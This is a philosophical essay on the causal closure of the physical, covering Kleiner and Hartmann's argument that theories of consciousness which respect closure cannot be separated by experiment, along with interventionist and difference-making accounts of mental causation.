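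On the other hand, the later definition handles chance better. Kleiner's 2019 set-up assumes that each physical state fixes a single trajectory. If physics is instead probabilistic, an experience could make one outcome more likely without changing which outcomes are possible. The set of allowed histories would stay the same, so the equation would not detect the change. P_P can contain probabilities, so comparing it with P_T would reveal the change.

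Neither definition mentions causes. Kleiner sees this as an advantage of stating closure in terms of laws, since there is no agreement on what causation is and the laws of fundamental physics don't refer to it.

### From ontological to epistemic closure

Kleiner and Hartmann argue that anyone who accepts ontological closure has to accept the epistemic kind as well. Their derivation goes roughly as follows.

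1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. So natural science can in principle explain every physical event that has an explanation at all.
3. The same goes for prediction and determination: if anything explains, predicts or determines a physical event, natural science can do so.
4. So natural science can eventually account for every physical event that a theory of consciousness explains, predicts or determines.
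5. So a theory of consciousness can't replace, alter or add to the scientific account of physical events.

The remarks by Kim and Jackson are there to support the step from 1 to 2. It needs two assumptions.

One is that "physical" means what natural science covers. Suppose the visual cortex contains non-mental particles that no scientist will ever detect, and that these particles occasionally make a neuron fire. If "physical" means non-mental, as Montero and Papineau propose, the particles are physical causes and ontological closure can be true. Yet natural science will never explain those firings, and a theory of consciousness that mentions the particles adds something to the scientific account. Kleiner and Hartmann concede in a footnote that their derivation works only if closure forbids new physical entities with effects that the physical sciences don't explain.

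This footnote concedes a lot, because the derivation no longer works for anyone who takes "physical" to mean non-mental. Gabbani observes that when philosophers let physics define the physical, they build an epistemological component into what they intended as a claim about the world. So Kleiner and Hartmann reach a conclusion about theories partly because their premise was already partly about theories.

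The derivation also assumes that natural science can in principle explain whatever has a sufficient physical cause. Gabbani denies that this follows automatically. If philosophers define "physical" independently of physics, a causal link could be physical even if physicists could never know about it.

Kleiner and Hartmann can answer this objection because their definition includes events that natural science merely *determines*. If earlier physical states and the laws of nature fix the firing of a neuron, the firing belongs to P_P, even if the calculation is too hard for anyone to do. So they apply their argument to weakly emergent phenomena, which physical laws fix but nobody can in practice derive from those laws. They also give a shorter derivation that doesn't rely on explanation. It starts from a wording by Montero and Papineau, on which preceding physical conditions and laws determine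 every physical event, insofar as anything does.

But the answer changes what P_P is. Laws determine events whether or not scientists have described them, so a P_P that contains everything the laws fix is closer to a list of what happens in the physical world than to a body of science.

There is another gap, at step 4. Closure is about events that occur, and a theory of consciousness may be false. If it predicts a burst of activity that never comes, natural science has no event to account for, and ontological closure gives no reason to expect the burst to appear in P_P. So the derivation shows only that, in a closed world, any theory whose claims about physical events are *true* obeys epistemic closure. Someone who believes in ontological closure therefore has good reason to propose only theories that obey epistemic closure. That is probably all that Kleiner and Hartmann need, and it fits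 their statement that a theory "must not" alter the scientific account.

### Worlds in which the two readings come apart

Suppose that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and that a certain neuron in the visual cortex always needs at least ten signals within a few milliseconds to fire. A theorist would then be wrong to propose that nine are enough while a person is seeing red because the nonphysical experience makes up the difference.

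Ontological closure is true here, but the theory, though false, breaks epistemic closure because it implies firings that natural science does not. A physiologist who recorded nine signals and a silent neuron while someone was seeing red would refute the theory without changing what it implies. Kremnizer and Ranchin's model may be a real example. If consciousness has nothing to do with quantum collapse, their model breaks epistemic closure in a world that may well be ontologically closed.

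Now suppose that the woman's experience of red is not physical, and that the experience and the firing in her visual cortex are each enough on their own to make her say "I'm seeing red". A correct theory of this world will include a non-physical cause of her words. Yet in the theory her neurons still fire exactly when neuroscientists expect them to, and each description in P_T has its counterpart in P_P, so the theory obeys epistemic closure.

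In this world, Montero's strong form of ontological closure is false, because a physical effect has a non-physical cause. Her weaker form, which is closer to the usual one, is true, because the neurons alone are sufficient for the effect. So the duplicating experience separates epistemic closure from the strong form only.

Distinguishing epistemic closure from the weaker form requires a stranger world, in which physical events have no sufficient physical causes but follow the same pattern they would if they had them. Occasionalism, which Nicolas Malebranche defended in the seventeenth century, describes such a world. It holds that God directly causes every event, so when one billiard ball strikes another, the collision is only the occasion on which God moves the second ball. If God always acts in the same regular way, physicists can predict everything they predict now. A theory of consciousness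 that keeps the physicists' account then satisfies epistemic closure, even though no physical event in such a world has a sufficient physical cause.

Few philosophers believe that the collision does not cause the second ball to move, but the view only has to be coherent for the epistemic and ontological readings to differ. A philosopher who thinks that causation is nothing more than regular succession will deny that it is coherent, because on that account the collision does cause the ball to move. Whether the two readings differ therefore depends partly on what causation is.

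Actual dualist theories can be harder to classify. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Bradford Saad's *A dualist theory of experience* requires that experiences cause physical effects without overdetermination and without observable violations of closure. A theory on which experiences altered the firing of neurons by an amount too small to measure would involve no observable violations but would still break epistemic closure, because epistemic closure depends on what a theory implies about neurons, not on whether anyone could detect it.

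### Deferring to science and being right about the brain

Did GNWT break epistemic closure by predicting the second prefrontal burst, which Ferrante and colleagues mostly failed to find?

Going by the map, it did. The burst was in P_T, and if P_P contains what actually happens in brains, there was often nothing in P_P to match it. But this verdict is strange, because the proponents of GNWT never suggested that consciousness interferes with neurons. They made a mistake about the brain, as neuroscientists often do.

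The definition seems to treat two properties as one. A theory has *deference* if its proponents intend its account of physical events to match whatever natural science finds, and so will correct it when neuroscientists show them to be wrong. It has *accuracy* if what it implies about physical events is true. GNWT was deferential but inaccurate about the burst. A theory can also be accurate without being deferential. If nine signals really were enough to fire the neuron while someone was seeing red, the theorist who proposed this would be right about the brain but would still have proposed a change to the neuroscience of the time.

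Kleiner and Hartmann's verbal definition, on which a theory must not posit changes to what natural science determines, is most naturally read as requiring the theory to defer to natural science. The map into P_P also requires the theory to be accurate. Kleiner and Hartmann come close to noticing this difference when they allow that weakly emergent theories "may be wrong about what they say about physical events", and that experiments might reveal this. They think such errors do no harm, because all these theories rely on the same underlying account of the physical world. That reliance amounts to deference, but a theory that is wrong about a physical event has no map into P_P.

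The 2019 definition is clearer on this point. A model can satisfy D_M = D_P even if its underlying physical theory is false, because it only has to reproduce that theory's solutions. For example, a researcher who attaches experiences to a poor model of the visual cortex has a theory that is deferential but inaccurate.

The function *f* from the same paper suggests how to separate the two properties in practice. It assigns an experience to each possible physical state without specifying which states occur, so a theory consisting only of *f* could not be wrong about the brain. Researchers also want to make predictions, such as that people who see a tomato will be in a particular physical state, and they can test these with a scanner. If a prediction fails, they can keep *f* and change the prediction, but if they insist on both, they are no longer deferring to neuroscience.

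So two deferential theories can disagree about the brain as long as their proponents make different guesses about it. This matters for Kleiner and Hartmann's argument that no experiment can distinguish between theories that obey closure, because a recording of brain activity can distinguish between two different guesses.

### Checking a theory without settling the metaphysics

A theory is deferential if adding it to natural science's account of physical events changes none of those events or their probabilities. Anyone who understands the theory can check this without first finding out what causes what in the brain.

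The answer doesn't depend on what experience is. Kleiner and Hartmann apply their definition to identity theories, functionalism and epiphenomenalism. They also apply it to illusionism, whose supporters try to explain why people have the illusion of being conscious. The test would work even for idealism. Kleiner describes a model by Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash in which only interacting conscious agents exist, and each agent perceives a world made up of the others. If the physical histories derived from such a model matched those of physics, the model would describe the physical as closed, even though nothing in it would be fundamentally physical.

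A fully physicalist theory can also break epistemic closure as clearly as interactionist dualism does. For example, a physicalist could propose that experience is an undiscovered physical field that makes some neurons fire early.

The check does require a baseline. In Kremnizer and Ranchin's model, Φ is computed from the system's physical state, so the new equation of motion contains only physical quantities. A physicist who had never thought about consciousness could adopt this equation as an unusual law of quantum collapse. The model changes the physics only relative to standard quantum mechanics, and anyone who classifies it has to state that baseline.

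Researchers can also adopt epistemic closure as a policy, without claiming that the world is closed. Gabbani reports a similar suggestion by Bas van Fraassen, who thinks physicalism is better understood as a commitment to let physics guide metaphysics than as a statement of fact. A neuroscientist who is undecided about dualism may still refuse to include experiences in the equations for neurons, because physiologists have managed well without them. No experiment would show this policy to be false, though the policy might turn out to be a bad one.

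The check is easiest when a theory comes with equations, but most theories don't. As Kleiner notes, researchers usually state GNWT directly in terms of brain physiology. They hold that a person can report what she sees once it has become conscious. This could mean that consciousness consists in broadcasting a signal, which makes the signal available to the regions that control speech. On that reading, the theory leaves neuroscience unchanged. It could also mean that the experience contributes something that the broadcast alone would not, in which case some neurons must behave differently because of it. Kleiner and Hartmann read GNWT in the first way, but they suspect that some experimenters have tacitly assumed something like the second.

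## The view that physics says nothing about causes

Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, relates the force on a body to its mass and acceleration. An engineer can use it to calculate either the force or the acceleration from the other, and the equation doesn't identify either as the cause. Most physical laws also work in both directions of time. From today's positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, an astronomer can calculate an eclipse next year or one a thousand years ago. Today's positions determine the past eclipse as much as the future one, but nobody thinks they caused the past one.

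Some philosophers and scientists conclude that both readings of closure start from a mistake. Physicists describe how states evolve and have good evidence for physical determination. Closure makes the further claim that physical events have physical *causes*, and Kleiner and Hartmann derive the epistemic reading mainly from this claim.

### Causes as things one could change

People who take this view usually adopt the interventionist account of causation, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, A causes B if changing A would change B but changing B would not change A. Heating a room raises the thermometer's reading. Warming the thermometer's bulb with your fingers also raises the reading, but the room gets no warmer. So the room's temperature causes the reading and not the reverse, even though the two normally rise and fall together.

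The change has to be an *intervention*, which sets A independently of its usual causes and affects B only through A. Without this condition, a falling barometer would count as a cause of storms. Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) gives a formal version. A causal model contains variables and, for each one, an equation specifying how it would respond to changes in the others. The equations use ":=" instead of "=" because they can't be reversed, so "reading := temperature" means that the temperature sets the reading. A variable X is a direct cause of Y in the model if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold all the other variables fixed.

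This account still relies on the idea of causation, since intervening on something means causing a change in it. It also doesn't make causation a matter of opinion. As Weslake points out, a causal claim is true because of what would happen under an intervention, and the model only represents that.

### Two languages for one brain

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, who work in mechano-informatics at the University of Tokyo, apply this account to closure in *Causal Stance* (2026).

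1. In the language of physics, physical determination holds, and nothing non-physical plays any part.
2. This language has no term for causes, so ontological closure is undefined in it.
3. The language of causes can express closure, because it has the asymmetric sign ":=".
4. In that language, researchers can divide a system's variables into physical and mental ones. If a mental variable appears on the right-hand side of the equation for a physical variable, closure is false.
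5. Replacing every ":=" with "=" turns the causal model back into a physical one. That model has to satisfy physical determination, so the mental variable has not brought in a new force.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call the two languages the physical stance and the causal stance. In the physical stance, "physical" covers everything in the brain, but in the causal stance it covers only part of what is there.

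Ohmura and Kuniyoshi use the distinction to defend anomalous monism, which Donald Davidson proposed in 1970. It combines three claims that seem to conflict: mental events cause physical events, causes and effects fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws about mental events. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi assign the claim about strict laws to the physical stance and the other two to the causal stance. They allow that in the causal stance even the laws for physical variables may not be strict.

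The second step holds for any wording of closure that uses the word "cause". But Papineau's 1990 wording, in terms of prior physical events and laws, doesn't use it, and neither does Kleiner's equation between two sets of physical histories. A physicalist could use one of these instead, but the other premises of the causal argument are about causes, so she would need a further reason to think that whatever determines the woman's words also causes them.

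Physics also probably doesn't leave the asymmetry out altogether. Pinching a thermometer is a physical event, and a physicist who knows the state of the room, the thermometer and the fingers can calculate what happens next, including that the room stays cold. The equations don't specify which changes count as interventions or which variables are worth tracking. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi themselves allow that physicists may one day explain the asymmetry.

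### The dual-laws model

The two authors offer a model of a brain-like system to show that closure can fail in the way they describe. Their *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) sets out the model more fully. The model's lower level consists of the states of neurons and synapses. Groups of neurons form networks, and each network computes a function from inputs to outputs.

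The upper level is an ordered list of some of these networks. The list defines an equation that the networks have to satisfy. For example, it might require that running network 1 and then network 2 gives the same result as running them in the opposite order. Any difference between the results is an error, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the neurons and synapses to reduce it. The list changes more slowly, according to its own laws, and each change gives the neurons a new equation to satisfy.

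Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, distinguish two kinds of cause using the formula *b* := *F*(*a*). People normally treat a change in *a* as the cause of a change in *b*, but in the dual-laws model the cause is a change in *F*. Similarly, a driver can press the pedal to speed up, or change gear, which alters how the car responds to the pedal.

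They then call the laws of the list "mental laws" and the list's influence on the neurons "mental causation". They think consciousness requires the feedback mechanism and ends when the feedback stops.

Whether this is mental causation or a new label for a physical process depends on what the list is made of. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what the boiler does, and the boiler doesn't turn the dial, so an interventionist can call the dial's setting a cause, but the dial is still a physical object. Physical things also do the selecting in the dual-laws model. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the upper level includes "other physical entities" besides those it shares with the lower level. Closure fails in the causal stance because they count this selecting circuitry as mental there. If "physical" means non-mental at the most basic level, as Montero and Papineau propose, the circuitry is physical,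 and the model gives no reason to think that closure fails in either language.

So closure fails here only because of how things are labelled. Whether brains contain such a control mechanism is an empirical question, because a brain that had one would respond differently if someone tampered with the selecting circuit. But this is a question about physiology, and finding the mechanism would not by itself be a reason to call the circuit mental. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi might accept much of this. They describe their dualism as descriptive rather than ontological, and they concede that without the causal asymmetry nobody could tell the model from an ordinary single-level system.

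### Causes that make a difference

Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, challenges closure without relying on any particular model of the brain. He asks what a "sufficient cause" is. The usual answer is an event that, together with the laws of nature and the circumstances, guarantees the effect.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon showed that this lets in too much. Suppose Mr Jones takes contraceptive pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so his taking them guarantees that he won't. The pills are irrelevant all the same, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them. Menzies therefore requires a cause to make a difference, which involves two conditions:

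- If the cause occurred, the effect would occur.
- If the cause did not occur, the effect would not occur.

To apply them, one considers the possible situations most like the actual one.

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, explain the idea with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson object and pecks. Since crimson is a shade of red, a crimson object guarantees a peck. But if the object had not been crimson, it might well have been scarlet, and the pigeon would still have pecked. If it had not been red, the pigeon would have left it alone. So the object's redness, rather than its exact shade, makes the difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

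Menzies thinks intentions are related to brain states in much the same way. Suppose a man intends to throw a ball, and a precise pattern of firing in his brain realises that intention. If that exact pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one would probably have realised the same intention, and he would still have thrown the ball.

| Candidate cause | Effect | Guarantees the effect? | Would the effect be absent without it? |
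|---|---|---|---|
| The object is red | The pigeon pecks | Yes | Yes |
| The object is crimson | The pigeon pecks | Yes | No, another red would do |
| The intention to throw | The arm moves | Yes | Yes |
| The exact firing pattern | The arm moves | Yes | No, a similar pattern would do |

This creates a problem for the causal argument. Its first and third premises are about causes, but its second is about sufficiency. All three can be true even if the intention is not identical to the firing. The firing guarantees the movement, the intention makes the difference to it, and there is only one difference-maker, so nothing is overdetermined. The argument becomes valid if the second premise says that every physical effect has a physical *difference-maker*, but Menzies thinks that premise is false. He relies on a proof, developed with Christian List, that if an intention makes a difference to a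 movement, and would have had the same effect if realised slightly differently, then its actual realiser does not make a difference to that movement. He adds that closure may still be true if it is stated in terms of sufficient causes.

His evidence from neuroscience seems to count against him, though. In macaque monkeys, intentions correspond to the combined firing rate of a group of neurons, and a few spikes more or less don't matter as long as that rate stays about the same. But a firing rate is a physical quantity, and it seems to pass both tests. The monkey's movement would then have a physical difference-maker, one less specific than the exact firing pattern. And if the rate and the intention both make a difference, the premise about overdetermination again becomes a reason to identify the two with each other.

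Menzies considers the related objection that one could join all the possible realisers of an intention with "or" and call the result a physical property. He replies that a long list of very different states need not be a physical property. This is plausible for a state like pain, which may take quite different forms in different animals, but much less plausible for a firing rate, which physiologists can measure with electrodes.

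### The reply that closure would fail everywhere

People act on intentions all day, so if Menzies is right, causal closure fails constantly when it is stated in terms of difference-makers. Bermúdez and Cahen call these violations "ubiquitous" and argue that Menzies has no good way of dealing with them.

Menzies could simply accept them. Bermúdez and Cahen reply with Kim's warning that, without closure, a complete theory of the physical world would have to mention non-physical causes, perhaps even Cartesian souls. The warning seems misplaced here, because on Menzies's view the neural firing still guarantees that the arm moves. A physicist could therefore leave out the intention and still predict the movement correctly from the neurons.

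He could go back to stating closure in terms of sufficiency. Bermúdez and Cahen object that closure is supposed to support the claim that nobody has to go outside physics to explain a physical event. If the intention, rather than the exact firing pattern, explains the movement, that claim is false. If the firing pattern explains it, then an explanation need not cite something without which the event would not have happened, though most philosophers think it must. This is their best point, but they assume that the exact firing pattern is the only physical explanation available. An explanation that cites the firing rate would meet this requirement and stay within natural science.

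Or he could say that the exact firing pattern does make a difference whenever an intention causes a movement. But then the same intention could not have had the same effect through a slightly different pattern. The main reason for distinguishing intentions from their realisers was that many different patterns could have the same effect.

### Completeness as a claim about explanation

Weslake first states completeness as a claim about explanation, that every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties. He then restates it as a claim about causal models. For every event there is a model, containing only physical variables, in which some physical cause is sufficient for the event whatever values the other variables take. The other possible values of that cause must also determine what happens, and adding mental variables to the model must never make the physical cause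 insufficient.

For the woman with the tomato, this means that some model of her brain is enough to determine what she says and what she would have said if her neurons had been in other states. Adding a variable for her experience of red would not require revising either result.

Weslake says that fundamental physics does not itself contain this claim. It is an open question whether its theories describe causes at all, and they represent continuous processes, which causal models can't. Getting from the success of physics to a complete causal model therefore takes an inference, but Weslake thinks that success does support completeness. This seems better than saying that closure is undefined. Although closure is not part of physics, it can be true as a claim about causes, and physicists' results can be evidence for it.

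Weslake accepts both completeness and mental causation, but rejects the principle that a complete explanation in one set of terms excludes an explanation in any other. Michael Baumgartner had argued that interventionists can't hold this position. If experiences depend on the brain, nobody can change an experience without changing the brain too, and the change in the brain might produce the effect by itself. Weslake replies that an experimenter has to hold fixed only those factors that could vary independently of the one under test. For example, an experimenter testing whether an object's redness makes a pigeon peck doesn't have to keep the object crimson while turning it green, because crimson is a shade of red.

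A dualist can't give this interventionist reply. If an experience could change while the brain stayed exactly the same, a model could include both as separate variables, and completeness implies that changing the experience alone would not affect what the woman says.

The interventionist test may also count too many things as causes. Weslake uses Michael Rescorla's example of a pocket calculator whose symbols get their meaning partly from its circuits and partly from how people interpret them. If someone changes the circuits so that a symbol means 7 instead of 5, while the interpretation stays the same, the answer on the display may change. By the interventionist test, the meaning is a cause of the answer. Yet the circuits would produce the same display if the symbols meant nothing to anyone. Weslake thinks interventionists still have to explain why mental states differ from the calculator's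 meanings. The difficulty arises for mental states that depend on more than the physical cause of the behaviour, as a thought about water may depend on the thinker's surroundings. Whether experiences of red also depend on more than that cause varies with one's theory of experience.

### Starting from explanations that work

In 1993, the philosopher Lynne Baker proposed that the debate start from "a range of explanations that have been found worthy of acceptance", both everyday and scientific, rather than from a doctrine about causation (quoted in Di Francesco and Tomasetta, 2015, *The End of the World?*). Tyler Burge, who held a similar view, gave the example of a man who rushes to the store because he believes his child will suffer without a certain medicine. Baker and Burge thought people have better reason to accept such explanations than to accept any metaphysical principle that conflicts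 with them. Baker concluded that the idea of a "complete cause" hardly makes sense.

Kim answered that most philosophers already accept mental causation, and that the problem is to say how it is possible. He added that a causal explanation is correct only if the event it cites really was a cause. Di Francesco and Tomasetta suggest a "negotiation model", in which we revise metaphysical principles in light of successful explanations, and vice versa. They think closure is a poor fixed point for that negotiation. They observe that it appears in no physics textbook, and that if scientists look only for physical causes, this reflects their method and doesn't show that the principle is true.

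Baker's approach gives good reason to accept that the woman said "red" because she saw red. People constantly rely on explanations like that, and the explanations usually work. But proponents of workspace theory and of integrated information theory can both accept this one, so its success doesn't show which process in her brain was the seeing.

### Whether the problem of testing returns

The difficulty about testing theories of consciousness can remain even if closure is not part of physics. Kleiner and Hartmann argue that no experiment can separate theories that respect closure, and their argument needs only the epistemic version, which covers events that natural science merely determines. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi insist on physical determination, so they still accept the version of closure that the argument needs.

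The part of the argument about data doesn't depend on causes either. Two copies of a hard disk can't hold different data unless at least one tiny region is magnetised differently. Kleiner and Hartmann place no restriction on what magnetised the regions. So even if the woman's experience caused the pattern on the disk, in the interventionist sense, the pattern still fixes the data.

Suppose two theorists agree on every physical state her brain passes through. One says the mental part is the circuit that selects the networks, and the other says the mental part is the signal broadcast across the workspace. Their causal models differ, but replacing ":=" with "=" in both models gives the same physical history, including the same words and the same file on the disk.

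An interventionist would suggest disrupting the selecting circuit with a magnetic pulse to see whether the woman still says "red". This could show whether her brain has the control mechanism that the dual-laws model describes. But the pulse is a physical event, and physical determination also applies to what follows it. If the two theorists also agree about how her brain responds to disturbances, they expect the same words after the pulse, though they may still disagree about whether it removed her experience or only her ability to report it.

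Ohmura and Kuniyoshi admit that intervening on the upper level would be hard in real brains, and suggest building the model in simulations or robots. That would make the interventions easier, but people would still disagree about which part of the machine, if any, was the experience.

Difference-making, unlike epiphenomenalism, gives a reason to treat the woman's report as evidence. If her experience depends on a brain state in the way Menzies supposes, her report can depend on the experience even though earlier physical states determine every word. But to check whether a report depends on an experience, researchers first have to decide which brain state realises the experience, and the theories disagree about that.

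## The argument that no experiment can separate theories that respect closure

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) argue in *The Closure of the Physical is Unscientific* that no experiment can separate theories that obey epistemic closure. Researchers have to store a result before they can analyse it, whether on a hard disk, on paper or, for a moment, in the sound waves of a spoken answer. Physical events determine what is stored. Theories that obey epistemic closure leave natural science's account of physical events unchanged, so they share one account of how the stored data came about. They therefore allow the same data in every experiment.

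In 2023 Kleiner and Hartmann gave the preprint a milder title, *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, and a more cautious abstract. They had originally described a fundamental flaw behind "most of the experiments conducted to date", but in the revision they changed "most" to "many".

### Two theories and a hundred trials

Suppose that seeing red is activity in region A of the visual cortex according to Theory A, and activity in region B according to Theory B. A researcher shows a woman a very faint red patch 100 times while a scanner records both regions. After each trial she presses one key if she saw red and another if she didn't.

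| Number of trials | Region A | Region B | Key she pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Active | Active | "Seen" |
| 20 | Quiet | Active | "Not seen" |
| 30 | Quiet | Quiet | "Not seen" |

Supporters of both theories accept every row and agree on what produced it, down to the neurons that moved her finger. But according to Theory A she saw red 50 times, and according to Theory B she saw it 70 times.

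On the 20 trials in the middle row, region B was active and she pressed "not seen". These trials count against Theory B only if the researcher assumes that her key presses match what she sees, which isn't part of either theory. Without that assumption, a supporter of Theory B can say, without contradicting anything in the file, that she did see red on those trials and that the signal never reached the part of her brain that controls her finger.

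Running more trials, using a better scanner or silencing region B with a magnetic pulse wouldn't help separate the two theories, as long as supporters of both expect the same recordings and key presses.

### From physical events to data

Kleiner and Hartmann extend this reasoning to all experiments. They write O_T for the class of data sets that can occur in an experiment M according to a theory T. A result inside O_T makes T more probable, and a result outside it makes T less probable. Two theories T and U are empirically indistinguishable if

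O_T = O_U

in every experiment to which both apply. One theory may also apply to experiments that the other doesn't cover, such as experiments on octopuses, so this is a weaker relation than what philosophers of physics call empirical equivalence.

Taken literally, the definition is too coarse. One theory might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and another might give it 90%. Both allow every possible sequence of 100 tosses, so O_T and O_U are the same, yet 100 tosses would almost certainly show which theory is better. Comparing the probabilities of the data sets as well fixes this problem without harming the argument, because theories that give the same account of physical events also give them the same probabilities.

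The next step concerns storage. A hard disk is coated with a thin magnetic film made up of tiny regions, each magnetised in one of two directions. The data on the disk are just the sequence of these directions. Paper stores data in the arrangement of ink molecules, and speech does so in changes in air pressure. Even the cable attached to a response key stores the result for an instant.

To put this in symbols, let E be the class of all physical events that could logically occur, and let R be the class of all records that a device D could hold. Given any set of physical events, there is a set of records that could be on D if those were the events of the actual world. Kleiner and Hartmann express this as a function:

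d_D: Pow(E) → Pow(R)

Pow(E) is the set of all subsets of E, so the function takes a set of events and returns a set of records. It can return more than one record because some of the events may happen by chance. If the events don't include the device, the function returns the empty set.

The function has to meet two conditions.

- **Language.** Redescribing the same events doesn't change the data. If ι is the map that pairs each of a theory's event descriptions with natural science's description of the same event, then d_D(ι(P_T)) = d_D(P_T).
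- **Containment.** Adding further events to a description that already includes the device doesn't change the data. If P ⊂ Q, and D is present in P, then d_D(P) = d_D(Q).

Suppose, for example, that a description of the laboratory already covers the disk. The containment condition then implies that adding the weather outside to the description does not change the file.

Usually only part of what is on the disk is the result of the experiment. Restricting d_D to that part gives a function d_M, and then

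d_M(P_T) = O_T.

With this equation, the results that a theory allows follow directly from the physical events in the theory. Kleiner and Hartmann stress that the equation uses no auxiliary assumptions, the extra claims that researchers normally need to derive a prediction.

### The proof

Let T and U be any two theories that obey epistemic closure, M any experiment to which both apply, and D the device that stores its results. P_P is natural science's account of physical events.

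1. Every physical event in either theory has a counterpart in natural science: ι_T: P_T → P_P and ι_U: P_U → P_P.
2. By the language condition, translating the events leaves the data unchanged: d_D(ι_T(P_T)) = d_D(P_T) and d_D(ι_U(P_U)) = d_D(P_U).
3. Both theories have to include the device, since without it there would be no experiment. So D is present in P_T and P_U, and also in their translations.
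4. The translated events are part of P_P, so ι_T(P_T) ⊂ P_P and ι_U(P_U) ⊂ P_P. By the containment condition, d_D(ι_T(P_T)) = d_D(P_P) = d_D(ι_U(P_U)).
5. Lines 2 and 4 together show that both theories put the same data on the disk: d_D(P_T) = d_D(P_U).
6. The same holds for the part of the data that is the result of the experiment: O_T = d_M(P_T) = d_M(P_U) = O_U.

The proof doesn't depend on the choice of experiment or theories, so all theories that obey epistemic closure are empirically indistinguishable. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it makes all the theories that obey it empirically indistinguishable. They offer this as one way of failing to be scientific, not as a general test of what counts as science.

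The theorem compares only theories that obey closure. It doesn't rule out an experiment that could separate one of them from a theory that breaks closure, such as Kremnizer and Ranchin's model, in which integrated information affects how quantum states evolve. Such an experiment could provide evidence against closure.

### Which theories the theorem covers

Kleiner and Hartmann apply the theorem to nearly every theory that researchers now test, including the workspace theory (GNWT), higher-order theories, illusionist theories and predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. They also apply it to attention schema theory, which traces people's belief that they are conscious to the brain's simplified model of its own attention, and to functionalism, the identity theory and epiphenomenalism in general.

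They exclude theories that alter the scientific account, such as Chalmers and McQueen's proposal about quantum collapse. They also exclude strong emergentism, but not weak emergentism. Strong emergentism holds that complex systems have new causal powers that the fundamental laws don't account for.

Integrated information theory (IIT) may seem an unlikely member of the list, because its supporters make some unusual predictions. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes one such prediction, that changing the connections within the network IIT identifies with consciousness should change experience, even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

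Suppose researchers weaken some of these connections in the woman's brain, and every neuron goes on firing exactly as before. According to IIT, the patch now looks different to her. But her finger moves only when motor neurons fire, so she presses the same keys. She can report a difference only if the weakened connections change the firing of some neurons. A rival theorist who accepts the same neuroscience will then expect the same change in firing, and the same key presses, as a proponent of IIT.

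### Earlier versions of the argument

The philosopher Michael Pauen had already made similar arguments against dualists. His *Painless Pain* (2000) concerns property dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical properties of physical things such as brains. His *Feeling Causes* (2006) concerns epiphenomenalism, particularly its claim that laws of nature connect each kind of brain state with a kind of experience. Kleiner and Hartmann present their proof as covering the general case.

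According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Michael Pauen* page, epiphenomenalists concede that experiences could logically vary while the brain stayed the same, but deny that the laws of nature permit it. Pauen objects that they could never find out. Suppose tomatoes looked red to the woman yesterday and look green to her today, with no relevant difference in her brain. She would still say "red". She wouldn't notice the change, because her memory of yesterday's tomato depends on traces in her brain, which on this view the experience did not affect.

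The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism describes a reply by Alexander Staudacher, who compares Pauen's challenge to the challenge to prove that one isn't a brain in a vat, which nobody expects physicists to do before they do physics. The entry also contains a parallel case against physicalism. If an experience were identical with a neural state combined with a phase of the Moon, while memories depended on the neural state alone, red might look different at full moon without anyone remembering the difference.

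The lunar theory supports Kleiner and Hartmann's view that the difficulty isn't unique to dualism. But it also suggests that some undetectable alternatives don't matter much, since nobody has any reason to believe this one. GNWT and IIT each have serious supporters and some experimental support, so it would be a real loss if no experiment could help us choose between them.

Kleiner gave an informal version of the storage argument in 2019, as a criticism of David Chalmers's programme for a science of consciousness. Chalmers wants to find "psychophysical laws" that connect physical processes with experiences, and assumes that the physical laws form a closed system. Kleiner imagines an experiment to decide between two such psychophysical laws. Physical laws alone determine the data stored on the experiment's hard drive, so the data would have been the same whichever psychophysical law was correct.

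In the same paper, Kleiner suggests that closure makes it impossible to communicate about experience. Suppose the woman tells a colleague how similar two shades of red look to her. What the colleague understands can depend on the woman's experience only through something physical, such as sound. If the sound depends only on earlier physical states, it doesn't depend on her experience, and neither does anything the colleague learns from it.

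Kleiner says that this isn't yet a formal argument, and an identity theorist can easily reply that if her experience is a brain state, the sound does depend on it. Even a dualist may not need the kind of dependence that Kleiner requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a brain event may convey knowledge of an experience simply because it would not have occurred without the experience. The proof about stored data is harder to answer, because two identity theorists can disagree about which brain state is the experience and still expect the same data.

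### What Kleiner and Hartmann conclude

Kleiner and Hartmann see two ways to take their result. Experimenters may not really accept closure, and may tacitly assume that the theories they test change something in the domain of natural science. In that case they should make the assumption explicit and improve the theories. Or they may accept closure, in which case the conclusions they have drawn from their experiments are in doubt. (The text describes this second group as experimenters who "do not implicitly adhere" to closure. That would make the two options the same, so the "not" is probably a slip.)

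Either way, they write, researchers must abandon closure, and theories of consciousness must explain how consciousness comes to determine reports. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because whether the world is closed doesn't depend on how convenient closure is for scientists. Kleiner made a more careful claim in 2019, that it makes no sense to pursue a science of consciousness while assuming closure, whether or not closure is true.

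Even the careful version of the argument assumes that researchers have only data to go on. Most people would reject the lunar theory because it adds a pointless complication, and they can do so without giving up closure. But Theory A and Theory B are equally simple, so choosing between them requires something other than simplicity.

### Whether a closed theory can be wrong about the brain

The proof seems to have received no detailed published reply. Albantakis cites it only in passing, for the suggestion that some theories of consciousness may be incompatible with physical principles. The objections below therefore don't come from a published critique, although Kleiner and Hartmann anticipate parts of them.

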